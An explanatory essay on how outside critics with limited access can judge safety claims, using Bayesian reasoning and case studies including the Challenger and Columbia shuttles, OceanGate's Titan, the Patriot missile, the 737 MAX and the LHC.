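A critic needs little access to point out that a design breaks a physical law, as the physics professor could do with his fuel calculation. The critic may also spot a part that has no backup and whose failure would be fatal. From December 1982, NASA listed the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, as such a part, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Anyone with the list could see the danger without being an expert on rubber. But a part with no backup may be reliable enough by itself, so the list alone did not show that the shuttle was unfit to fly.

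A critic with little access can often show that nobody has good evidence a system will work, because missing tests can be easy to see. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, objected to launching it in the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. The engineers knew much more about the boosters' seals than an outsider would, but an outsider could have made this objection from those two temperatures alone. The objection showed that nobody had good evidence the seals would work in such cold, though it did not prove that they would fail.

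A reviewer mainly needs competence to notice a hazard missing from the requirements, such as slush on a runway. She needs far more access to judge whether two backup systems would fail independently, or how well the manufacturer checked its work. Scientific reviewers also lack access. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published research, they seldom have the data or software behind a paper, so they can't check the most important parts of its analysis.

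In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a mathematical tool called Crater, which was not meant for debris that large. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that when the engineers told managers the strike did not threaten the flight, there was little discussion of the assumptions behind that conclusion. An outsider who heard only the conclusion could not have known that the tool was unsuitable.

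### How much should an alarm change your mind?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow by counting. Suppose that 20% of new designs have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer has a 30% chance of raising the alarm about a flawed design. She also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound one. If she reviews 1,000 designs, the results should look like this on average:

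| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No serious flaw | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 designs she warns about, 60 have a serious flaw. Her alarm therefore raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 60%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

P(flaw | alarm) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.60

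The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a flaw given that she has raised an alarm. Of the 900 designs she says nothing about, 140 have a flaw, so her silence lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 16%. The drop is small because she misses 70% of the flaws.

A 30% detection rate is close to the rate found in an experiment with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on* describes how researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of medical trials. Safety reviewers usually have more time and can ask more questions, so they may do better. Still, if each of the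 four magnet reviews had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, all four would miss it about a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the reviewer raises false alarms about 30% of sound designs. She still warns about 60 flawed designs, but also about 240 sound ones. Only 20% of her 300 alarms are right, which is the same as the share of all designs that are flawed. Her alarm carries no information because she is as likely to raise it about a sound design as a flawed one. The same is true of a critic who objects to every design, even though she catches every flaw.

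Warnings deserve more weight than reassurance only when they come from a reviewer who misses many flaws but rarely raises a false alarm. Another reviewer might catch 90% of flaws but raise false alarms about 30% of sound designs. If a design has a 20% chance of being flawed, her alarm raises that to about 43% and her silence lowers it to about 3%. Her silence is the stronger evidence, because it divides the odds of a flaw by seven, while her alarm only triples them.

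An aircraft reviewer's false-alarm rate is hard to measure, as is her calibration. But if she raises an alarm and explains her reasons, other engineers can test the part she is worried about and may be able to settle the matter, whatever her record. They have no such starting point when a reviewer finds nothing.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

The manufacturer doesn't only wait for criticism. It also calculates how unlikely a catastrophe is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. To find the actual probability, one must allow for the chance that the argument is wrong:

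P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose the manufacturer calculates that a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing catastrophically in an hour of flight. An outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the hourly risk would be 10⁻⁴. The total is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁶. That is a thousand times the manufacturer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the manufacturer refined its calculation and got 10⁻¹², the total would hardly change.

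Ord and colleagues describe three ways an argument can go wrong. Its theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay generates heat. Its model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Its calculations may contain a mistake, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999.

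The obvious objection is that the outsider guessed both the 1% and the 10⁻⁴. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available. They use biomedical papers to estimate the chance that an argument is unsound. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggests they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Johnson applies error rates of one in 100 and one in ten to the LHC's safety assessment. The higher rate comes from a study of statistical results in *Nature* and the *BMJ*. Ord and colleagues report that most of the errors it found were in rounding or copying. Few such errors would overturn a paper's conclusion, so one in ten is probably too pessimistic for a carefully reviewed safety argument.

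The other guess is worse, because there is hardly any evidence about how dangerous a system is when the argument for its safety fails. The total risk depends heavily on this guess. If the outsider had put the risk in that case at 10⁻⁸, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, almost exactly what the manufacturer claimed.

A safety argument can also be flawed without the system being dangerous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up near New York, physicists considered whether it might destroy the Earth. They argued that it would not, partly because natural collisions between particles had not already done so. Five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to ask the question, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk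 below 10⁻¹² a year. An earlier analysis had put it below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Ord and colleagues' best answer to the objection is to use the formula to set a lower limit on the total risk, P(X | not A) × P(not A). Anyone who accepts a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and still believes that the risk is no more than 10⁻⁹, must believe that the risk would be at most 10⁻⁷ even if the argument were unsound. An outsider can then ask the manufacturer why it would be so low. The manufacturer might point to a backup that doesn't depend on the argument, or to years of service by a similar aircraft. This seems the right use of the formula, since it doesn't require anyone to believe the outsider's guesses.

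They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. In their example, their method raises a claimed risk of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the claimed figure should stand, the weighted average of the two figures is about 10⁻⁷.

A second argument for safety can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the outsider's estimate falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸. But if both arguments assume that pilots will react within four seconds, a slower reaction may undermine both.

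The outsider can also test the guess against a new aircraft's record in service. If 33 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in their first year, they accumulate about 100,000 hours. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the chance of no failures in those hours would be about one in 20,000. A year without failures would almost rule out the rate that worried the outsider, but it would do little to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times too high.

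### Who has to prove what?

If the evidence is incomplete, the decision may depend on which side has to prove its case. Thiokol at first recommended delaying the Challenger launch. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, NASA officials objected that the engineers could not prove what they feared. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

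The engineers who studied the foam strike on Columbia were in a similar position. They wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras or telescopes, but a manager at NASA's main shuttle contractor said that NASA would ask for them only if there was a "mandatory need". Most of the team didn't know what that meant. NASA had already asked the military to prepare to take pictures, then cancelled the request within 90 minutes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. They couldn't get the pictures without first showing that the damage was bad, which they needed the pictures to do. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its seven astronauts.

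The rival's engineer would have the same problem if the manufacturer showed its test data only to people who had already found a flaw. This is a good reason to put the main burden on the manufacturer. It has the data, and it profits from selling the aircraft, while passengers bear most of the danger.

But a manufacturer can't prove that nothing will ever go wrong, and a critic can always ask for one more precaution. Herley worries that security rules accumulate this way, because a new attack can justify adding a rule, but no observation can show that a rule is unnecessary. Extra precautions, such as extra engines, can even make an aircraft more dangerous. Help Net Security's *How Brandolini’s law informs our everyday infosec reality* also notes that a false alarm in computer security is very easy to raise, but showing that it is harmless can take a lot of work.

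It seems fairest to ask the critic to say what might fail and what evidence would satisfy her, and to ask the manufacturer to provide that evidence. The strength of the case she needs should depend on what she wants done. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion accident if it found the flaw she fears. On cost alone, the test is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of finding that flaw. She would need much stronger evidence to justify grounding a whole fleet. Photographing Columbia's wing was more like running the test than grounding a fleet, since the main drawbacks managers mentioned were delays to the mission and its experiments.

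Manufacturers may also search poorly for evidence against themselves. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports Leveson's criticism that people who write safety cases tend to presume that the system is safe enough, then look for evidence that it is. John Ellis, a physicist who worked on an LHC safety report, told a magazine in 2010 that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion", though he accepted that other physicists had a right to expect them. He may well have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who is sure of the answer is less likely to find a mistake. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends having one team argue that a system is safe while another looks for holes in the argument. Ord and colleagues suggest much the same, with the two teams taking turns to criticise each other.

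### Safeguards the critic has not seen

Designers often reply that a critic has found a weakness in one part without knowing about the safeguards elsewhere. In 2019 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, said he had found flaws in the Boeing 787's software that might help an attacker reach its more important systems. Boeing said IOActive had looked at only one part of the aircraft's network, with "rudimentary tools" (ABC7 Chicago, *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says*, 2019). Boeing also said it had tested the findings in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that existing defences prevented the attacks.

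Santamarta had acknowledged this limit. "We don't have a 787 to test, so we can't assess the impact," he said, as quoted in Schneier's *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*. He claimed only that the flaws should not have been there, which he could support from the software alone. To show that the aircraft was in danger, he would have needed to know what protections separated the flaws from the flight controls.

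Boeing's reply was, in effect, that critics with little access often raise false alarms. That is plausible, because engineers add safeguards so that one weakness won't cause a disaster. But the reply is weaker against a critic who says that a test is missing or that a design breaks a physical law. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to show the safeguards to somebody. The FAA said that it was satisfied with the assessment of the 787, and that it did not disclose details of companies' protections, for security and commercial reasons. Secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of defences could help an attacker, but it means that outsiders have to trust the FAA's judgement. That judgement is less reliable if the agency has seen only a summary, as happened with MCAS.

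The designers may also be wrong about their own safeguards. When engineers used the Crater tool to estimate the damage to Columbia, it predicted that the foam could have gone all the way through the protective tiles. They discounted this result partly because the tiles had a stronger inner layer that Crater did not account for, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a piece of foam that size. A designer who answers a critic by pointing to a safeguard should show that it works in the conditions the critic is worried about.

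## When have outside experts been right or wrong about safety?

Boeing rejected Santamarta's findings about the 787, and the public had no way to check who was right. In some other disputes, an accident or later investigation has settled at least part of the question. The five outsiders described here range from a physicist who could question almost anyone at NASA to campaigners who sued to stop a particle accelerator.

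### Feynman on the space shuttle

Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He had not designed any part of the shuttle, but he could read NASA's certification rules and the records of its reviews before each flight. He also interviewed managers and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre and talked informally with engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines.

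Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers put the risk higher than managers did. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

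He compared this with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which a range safety officer had compiled. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from early design errors that engineers had since fixed, so he thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature rocket. Very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

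Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance at 1 in 10,000, while NASA engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. Marshall's estimate was over 30 times Rocketdyne's. Rocketdyne's engineers may have been more optimistic because they knew more about the engines or were more attached to them.

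Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' history. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that meant at least one surprise per 500 uses of an engine. A shuttle had three engines, but it could survive some failures. He concluded that unknown problems alone made it hard to put the risk from the engines below 1 in 500 per mission, and known problems would add to that risk.

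He also found that NASA had changed what it counted as a failure. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings in the booster joints, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case the damage reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. He compared this to calling a bridge safe because a beam had cracked only a third of the way through. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade in an engine as a failure. NASA had stopped doing so and counted only blades that broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

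Feynman also praised some of what he examined, which makes his criticisms more believable. He approved of the way the shuttle's flight software was checked, with an independent group testing each new version as if it were a customer. That group had found an unexpected error only about six times, and he urged managers not to cut back on its tests.

The shuttle fleet flew 110 more times after Challenger and lost one shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA's managers estimated, the chance of any loss in 110 flights would have been about 1 in 900. At 1 in 100, it would have been about two in three. One loss is too little evidence to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, but it fits Feynman's estimate, "of the order of a percent", far better than the managers'. Feynman may even have underestimated the risk in the shuttle's early years. In 2011, NASA's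 own analysts looked back and put the risk on the first flights at around one in ten.

Feynman did not foresee what destroyed Columbia. The foam that hit its wing came from the external fuel tank, and he noted that nobody had studied the tank the way he had studied the engines. He got the overall risk about right because he knew the record of similar rockets and knew that NASA was explaining away its warnings. Much of his evidence came from engineers, and outsiders without his access would not have known how far those engineers disagreed with their managers.

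### The submersible builders' letter about Titan

The company OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Submersibles for such depths usually have a spherical steel or titanium hull. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends, a new design for carrying people to the deep ocean, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*.

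OceanGate presented its plans at a Marine Technology Society meeting in 2017, and several specialists doubted that carbon fibre would withstand the pressure or repeated deep dives. At a conference in February 2018, members of the industry decided to write to OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the number of signatories as more than 20, while a New York Times story that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran as *OceanGate was warned of potential ‘catastrophic’ problems with Titanic mission* gives it as more than three dozen. Coast Guard investigators filed the letter as a Marine Technology Society (2018) document, but the society never formally sent it because its board thought the letter fell outside the society's rules, though Rush did receive a draft.

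Many of the signatories knew how to build or operate submersibles, but they had seen little of Titan beyond what OceanGate chose to present and advertise. The letter warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic", but it did not say that the hull would break, or how. It also called the company's marketing misleading. OceanGate advertised that Titan would meet or exceed the safety standards of DNV-GL, a classification society, which checks vessels against technical rules, but did not appear to intend to follow those rules. The signatories accepted testing as a valid way to prove a new technology, but they wanted DNV-GL or a similar body to review and witness the tests. They also admitted that they had a stake in the matter, because one accident could ruin their whole industry's reputation.

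Rush telephoned Will Kohnen, the chairman of the society's submersibles committee, to complain. In a Reuters interview carried by Marine Technology News, Kohnen said they "agreed to disagree". According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush also said he was leaving the association, and Kohnen answered that Rush couldn't leave because he had never paid to join.

By the end of 2018, the letter's warning about Titan could have seemed like a false alarm. The submersible had made an uncrewed dive to 4,000 metres in June, and in December Rush took it to 3,939 metres alone. OceanGate announced that the December dive had completely validated its engineering.

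In April 2019, the owner of another submersible rode in Titan on a dive to 3,760 metres and heard sharp noises like gunshots. He emailed Rush three days later that the noises seemed to come from a flaw in one area of the hull, which the pressure was making worse. Less than six weeks after that, a Titan pilot found a crack in the carbon fibre. A former director of engineering said it was about four feet long and ran a third of the way around the hull. The submersible owner knew much the same things as the people who had signed the letter, but one dive let him say roughly what was wrong and where.

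OceanGate retired that hull and built another, which dived to the *Titanic* in 2021 and 2022. It imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including Rush. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the federal accident investigators' report, attributed the implosion to an inadequate engineering process that never established how strong or durable the hull was. Layers of the hull had probably begun to separate by the end of dive 80, and the company should have taken *Titan* out of service then. But it misread the data from its own sensors and kept diving until dive 88.

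These findings support the letter's complaint about how OceanGate tested Titan. The hull that imploded was built after the letter was written, but the complaint still applied five years later because a poor testing process can miss flaws in a new hull too. The findings do not show that the signatories foresaw the separation of the layers. The U.S. Coast Guard also concluded that the lack of third-party oversight helped Rush ignore inspections and data.

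Some of OceanGate's own senior staff were worried too, so the company could not fairly have dismissed the letter because its critics had not seen the hull. Its director of marine operations reported safety problems in January 2018 and asked for more tests of the hull. The company fired him within days of a meeting about his report. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles such cases, but it had a backlog and never began the investigation. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks early action might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* plans. In 2019 the company also fired its director of engineering after he refused to approve an expedition to the *Titanic*.

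### Postol, the Patriot and secret data

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces fired Patriot air-defence missiles at the Scud missiles that Iraq launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. During the war, President Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. By 1992 the Army was claiming success in about 70% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former scientific adviser to the head of the US Navy, argued in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92 that even these figures were far too high. He knew the field but did not have the Army's classified records. He used reports of damage in Israel and later, with his colleague George Lewis, television footage of the engagements. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly further, and they tended to break up on the way down, so a Patriot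 could explode near a piece of debris while the warhead kept going. Lewis and Postol found no clear case in the footage of a Patriot destroying a warhead, and Postol suggested that the system might have failed almost completely.

The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, replied that he lacked the classified data. Other critics said that news cameras were too slow to show what had happened. A Scud falling at two kilometres a second travels 67 metres between frames of a camera recording 30 frames a second, so the camera can easily miss the moment of a hit. This is a fair objection to relying on any single frame, but it is less convincing when the footage later shows an explosion on the ground where the warhead landed.

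The General Accounting Office, which could see the Army's records, reported in September 1992 that there was not enough data to determine conclusively how well the Patriot had performed. It found the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The other 91% had not necessarily failed, so this did not confirm Postol's most pessimistic suggestion, but the secret data did not justify the Army's confidence either. An Army general also told Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. This definition of success made the Army's record look better than it was, as NASA's definition had done for its turbine blades.

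An organisation can say "you haven't seen the secret data" whether or not the data support its position, so the reply alone is hardly evidence that the critic is wrong. The reply has more force when the criticism depends on secret facts, such as how a warship's defences would handle a new missile, than when it relies on results anyone can see, such as craters. A reasonable answer is to let somebody with clearance and no stake in the result read the records, then publish a conclusion without the secrets. The General Accounting Office did roughly this. If an organisation refuses even that kind of check, outsiders have good reason to discount the secret evidence it says it has.

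Postol's dispute was about whether a weapon worked, which is easier to judge from outside than whether an aircraft is safe. Dozens of engagements took place within weeks, many on camera, while catastrophic airliner failures are too rare to count this way. But manufacturers can give the same reply about secret data when the question is safety, and a regulator may be able to check it the same way.

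The Patriot's effectiveness also affected the safety of the people relying on it. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired, because a tiny timing error in its computer had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running until the radar was looking for the Scud nearly 700 metres from the right place. Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The Israelis had not designed the Patriot, but they were able to identify a serious problem because they had operated it and recorded how it behaved.

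### Travis on the 737 MAX

In April 2019, a month after the second 737 MAX crash, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer*. Its author, Gregory Travis, had written software for more than 40 years and flown light aircraft for 30, but he did not work on airliners and had no access to Boeing's files.

Investigators later confirmed several of Travis's main criticisms. He said that MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, relied on one sensor when it could have compared readings from the aircraft's two. He also said that Boeing had wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and that the FAA had left too much of its work to people the manufacturer paid. But the *Seattle Times* had reported a month earlier that MCAS relied on a single sensor, so Travis deserves more credit for explaining the problem to a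 wide audience than for finding it.

He also wrote that Boeing had built a "dynamically unstable" airframe and used software to hide the fact. He reasoned that the new engines, which were larger and further forward, produced lift of their own when the nose was high and so pushed it higher still. Aeronautical specialists accepted that the engines had this effect but not that it made the aircraft unstable. After a disturbance, an unstable aircraft swings further and further from its original attitude. The MAX's milder problem was that the control column became easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, while the rules require it to become harder. European regulators flew the MAX with MCAS switched off before letting it return to service in 2021, and concluded that it was stable.

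This criticism of Travis was not obvious to everyone in 2019. That year, the international team that reviewed the MAX's certification asked the FAA to check how the aircraft stalled without MCAS, in case the airframe itself was unsafe. Travis was right that somebody needed to ask the question, but he wrote as if he already knew the answer, and finding it takes flight-test data or a good aerodynamic model.

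He was more plainly wrong about the controls when he described the computer as pushing the pilots' control columns forward with a force that could exhaust them. MCAS moved the stabiliser, not the columns.

He may even have misjudged the software. He blamed a lazy culture among software developers, who he said can fix their mistakes later with an update. But the program largely met Boeing's requirements. The errors were in those requirements and in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, so a programmer who followed the requirements perfectly would have produced the same dangerous system.

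Many people were making the same criticisms as Travis, so Boeing did not need to answer him point by point. Later that April, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the company had followed its usual steps in designing and certifying MCAS. This did not address the criticism that the failure of a single sensor could cause a crash, and Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors.

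### The black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The European laboratory CERN built the LHC to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. In some speculative theories, such collisions could produce microscopic black holes. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the project until someone had shown it was safe. They feared that a black hole might sink into the Earth and swallow it. Wagner had studied physics and worked in radiation safety, but he was not a particle physicist. He would have had little trouble getting access to the physics in dispute, which was in published papers, but understanding it was harder.

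Five physicists, most of them at CERN, published a safety review that June. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, so they wanted an argument that would hold without it. They pointed out that cosmic rays, many with more energy than the LHC can produce, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. By their estimate, the Earth had already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

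Critics had a good objection to this. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at almost the speed of light and might fly through the Earth. The LHC's protons collide head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in a companion paper. Some stars, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, are so dense that they would stop even a very fast black hole. If trapped black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old ones. Any black hole that grew too slowly to destroy those stars would also grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun died.

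Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, proposed a different danger that August. He calculated that a slowly evaporating black hole might release a destructive amount of radiation. Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks that he had combined equations that did not apply under the same conditions. Because Plaga had shown his working, they could point to the step they thought invalidated his warning.

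The Hawaii court dismissed the lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding who was right about the physics. The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010, and experimenters who looked for microscopic black holes found none. This counts against theories that predict the LHC would produce many of them, but it doesn't quite refute the claim that a disaster might happen, so the case against Wagner and Sancho rests mostly on the evidence from old stars. Their lawsuit was still somewhat useful, because public worry encouraged physicists to examine the cosmic-ray argument more carefully and repair its weakest point.

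### What the critics could see and what they claimed

| Case | Competence in the field | Access | Main claims | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | Physics, with much help from engineers | Wide | Risk near 1 in 100 per flight | Fits the later record |
| Titan | High | Little | Testing and outside review were inadequate | Investigators agreed |
| Patriot | High | Public footage and damage reports | The Army's success rates were far too high | Records could not support the Army's rates, but the true rate is unknown |
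| 737 MAX | Software and light aircraft | Public reports | MCAS relied on one sensor, and the airframe was unstable | Right about the sensor, wrong about the airframe |
| Large Hadron Collider | Mostly low | Published physics | Collisions might destroy the Earth | Dense stars give strong evidence against it |

Critics with little access did best when they said that the insiders had not proved their case. The submersible builders could see that no independent body was checking Titan's tests, and Postol could see that television footage did not match the Army's numbers. Both had less basis for saying what the system would actually do. The builders' letter said little about that. Postol suggested that Patriot had failed almost completely, which remains unproven. Travis went wrong when he went further and described how the MAX would fly.

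A critic can also be right about one thing and wrong about another, so it makes little sense to accept or reject everything he says. A reader of Travis's article in 2019 could have believed what it said about the sensor, which a simple description of MCAS would confirm, and asked an aeronautical engineer about the rest. In the LHC case, more access would not have helped Wagner much, but a critic who knew particle physics could have tested the reply himself.

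### Why famous warnings can't give a success rate

Four of these five critics were at least partly right, but that doesn't show that outside experts usually are, because people remember warnings mainly for what happened afterwards. Investigators recovered the letter about Titan because five people had died. If OceanGate had gone bankrupt in 2020, few people outside the industry would have heard of the letter. When an engineer calls an aircraft dangerous and it then flies safely for 30 years, nobody holds a public inquiry into the warning.

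Famous cases can make outside experts seem right far more often than they are. Suppose outside experts give 1,000 serious warnings, of which 100 are right, and people remember 80% of the correct warnings, because an accident or scandal follows, but only 2% of the mistaken ones. They would remember 80 correct warnings and 18 mistaken ones. Someone who looked up the famous cases would find that the experts had been right 82% of the time, when the real figure was 10%.

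The few mistaken warnings that people remember are also unusual. The LHC lawsuit became famous because it was about the end of the world, and it is weak evidence of how often an experienced engineer is wrong about a hydraulic pump.

Some correct warnings are also never confirmed, because people act on them and prevent the accident. If OceanGate had let a classification society test its hull, and the society had rejected it, there would have been no implosion to prove the letter right. Rush might have kept telling people that a timid industry had blocked a good submersible. A list of warnings also leaves out the accidents that no outsider predicted, and we need to count those to know what share of dangers outsiders catch.

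To find a real success rate, someone would have to collect warnings before knowing how they turned out. A regulator could record every outside objection it received in a given year, including what the critic expected to fail and how soon, and follow them all for a decade or more. It would also have to decide in advance when to check the result. The letter about Titan would have looked mistaken in December 2018, after Rush's solo dive, and far more credible six months later, when his pilot found the crack.

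## How can a non-specialist choose between experts who disagree?

A university's travel manager has to decide whether staff may fly on a new airliner. One of the manufacturer's engineers says the aircraft is safe. A professor of electronics, who has seen only the manufacturer's published drawings, says it is unsafe because its two flight-control computers draw cooling air from the same duct. If something blocked the duct, she says, both computers could overheat and fail together. The manager knows nothing about aircraft electronics and can't learn enough before tickets go on sale.

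The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he argues that a novice who can't judge the experts' reasons may still be able to tell which expert is more likely to have good ones, just as a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He thought Hardwig was too pessimistic in describing a layman's trust in experts as blind. Goldman suggests looking at the arguments the experts exchange, whether other experts agree, what the people who certify experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

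### What the two experts say to each other

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice can't find out whether it is true and *exoteric* if he can. A statement about how long a flight-control computer can run without cooling air is esoteric for the travel manager. The statement that the professor has read the test reports is exoteric, because the manager can ask her.

A novice can rarely follow an expert's whole argument, because most of it depends on specialist knowledge. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much.

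Suppose the engineer replies that each computer can run for 40 minutes without cooling and that a sensor would warn the crew. The professor has no answer, perhaps only because she has never seen the temperature tests. In that case, the engineer seems to be winning because he has more access. His access does make him better placed to know the truth, but it doesn't show that the tests support him. A manufacturer can win many arguments this way by keeping its file confidential.

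The manager would do better to ask whether anyone has blocked the duct in a test with both computers running. If the engineer says yes and gives the date and result, someone with access can check his claim. If he talks about his 25 years in the industry instead, he may have no such test to cite.

### When does a second opinion count?

Suppose that ten of the engineer's colleagues also say the aircraft is safe. Goldman thinks the manager should first ask how they came to agree. He imagines a guru whose followers adopt all the guru's beliefs. Anyone who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are.

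He shows this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that the aircraft is safe, X the engineer's statement that it is, and Y a colleague's agreement. The ratio for the engineer alone is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and for the two together it is

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

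Suppose the engineer would call 95% of safe aircraft safe, but also 50% of unsafe ones. His likelihood ratio is 95/50, or 1.9. If the manager first thought there was an 80% chance that the aircraft was safe, the odds were 4 to 1. The engineer's opinion raises them to 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. Agreement from a colleague who always repeats what the engineer says multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 88%. The same is true of a colleague who is only 40% likely to agree with him, whether or not the aircraft is safe.

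An independent reviewer would make a difference. Suppose she agrees with the engineer's approval of an aircraft 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. Her agreement triples the odds that the aircraft is safe, raising the probability to about 96%. Goldman says she can start from the engineer's reasons and still be independent, provided she looks for objections he missed and might have found one that changed her mind.

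A small group of independent experts can deserve more trust than a larger group whose members copy each other. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group formed its beliefs shouldn't side with the creationists.

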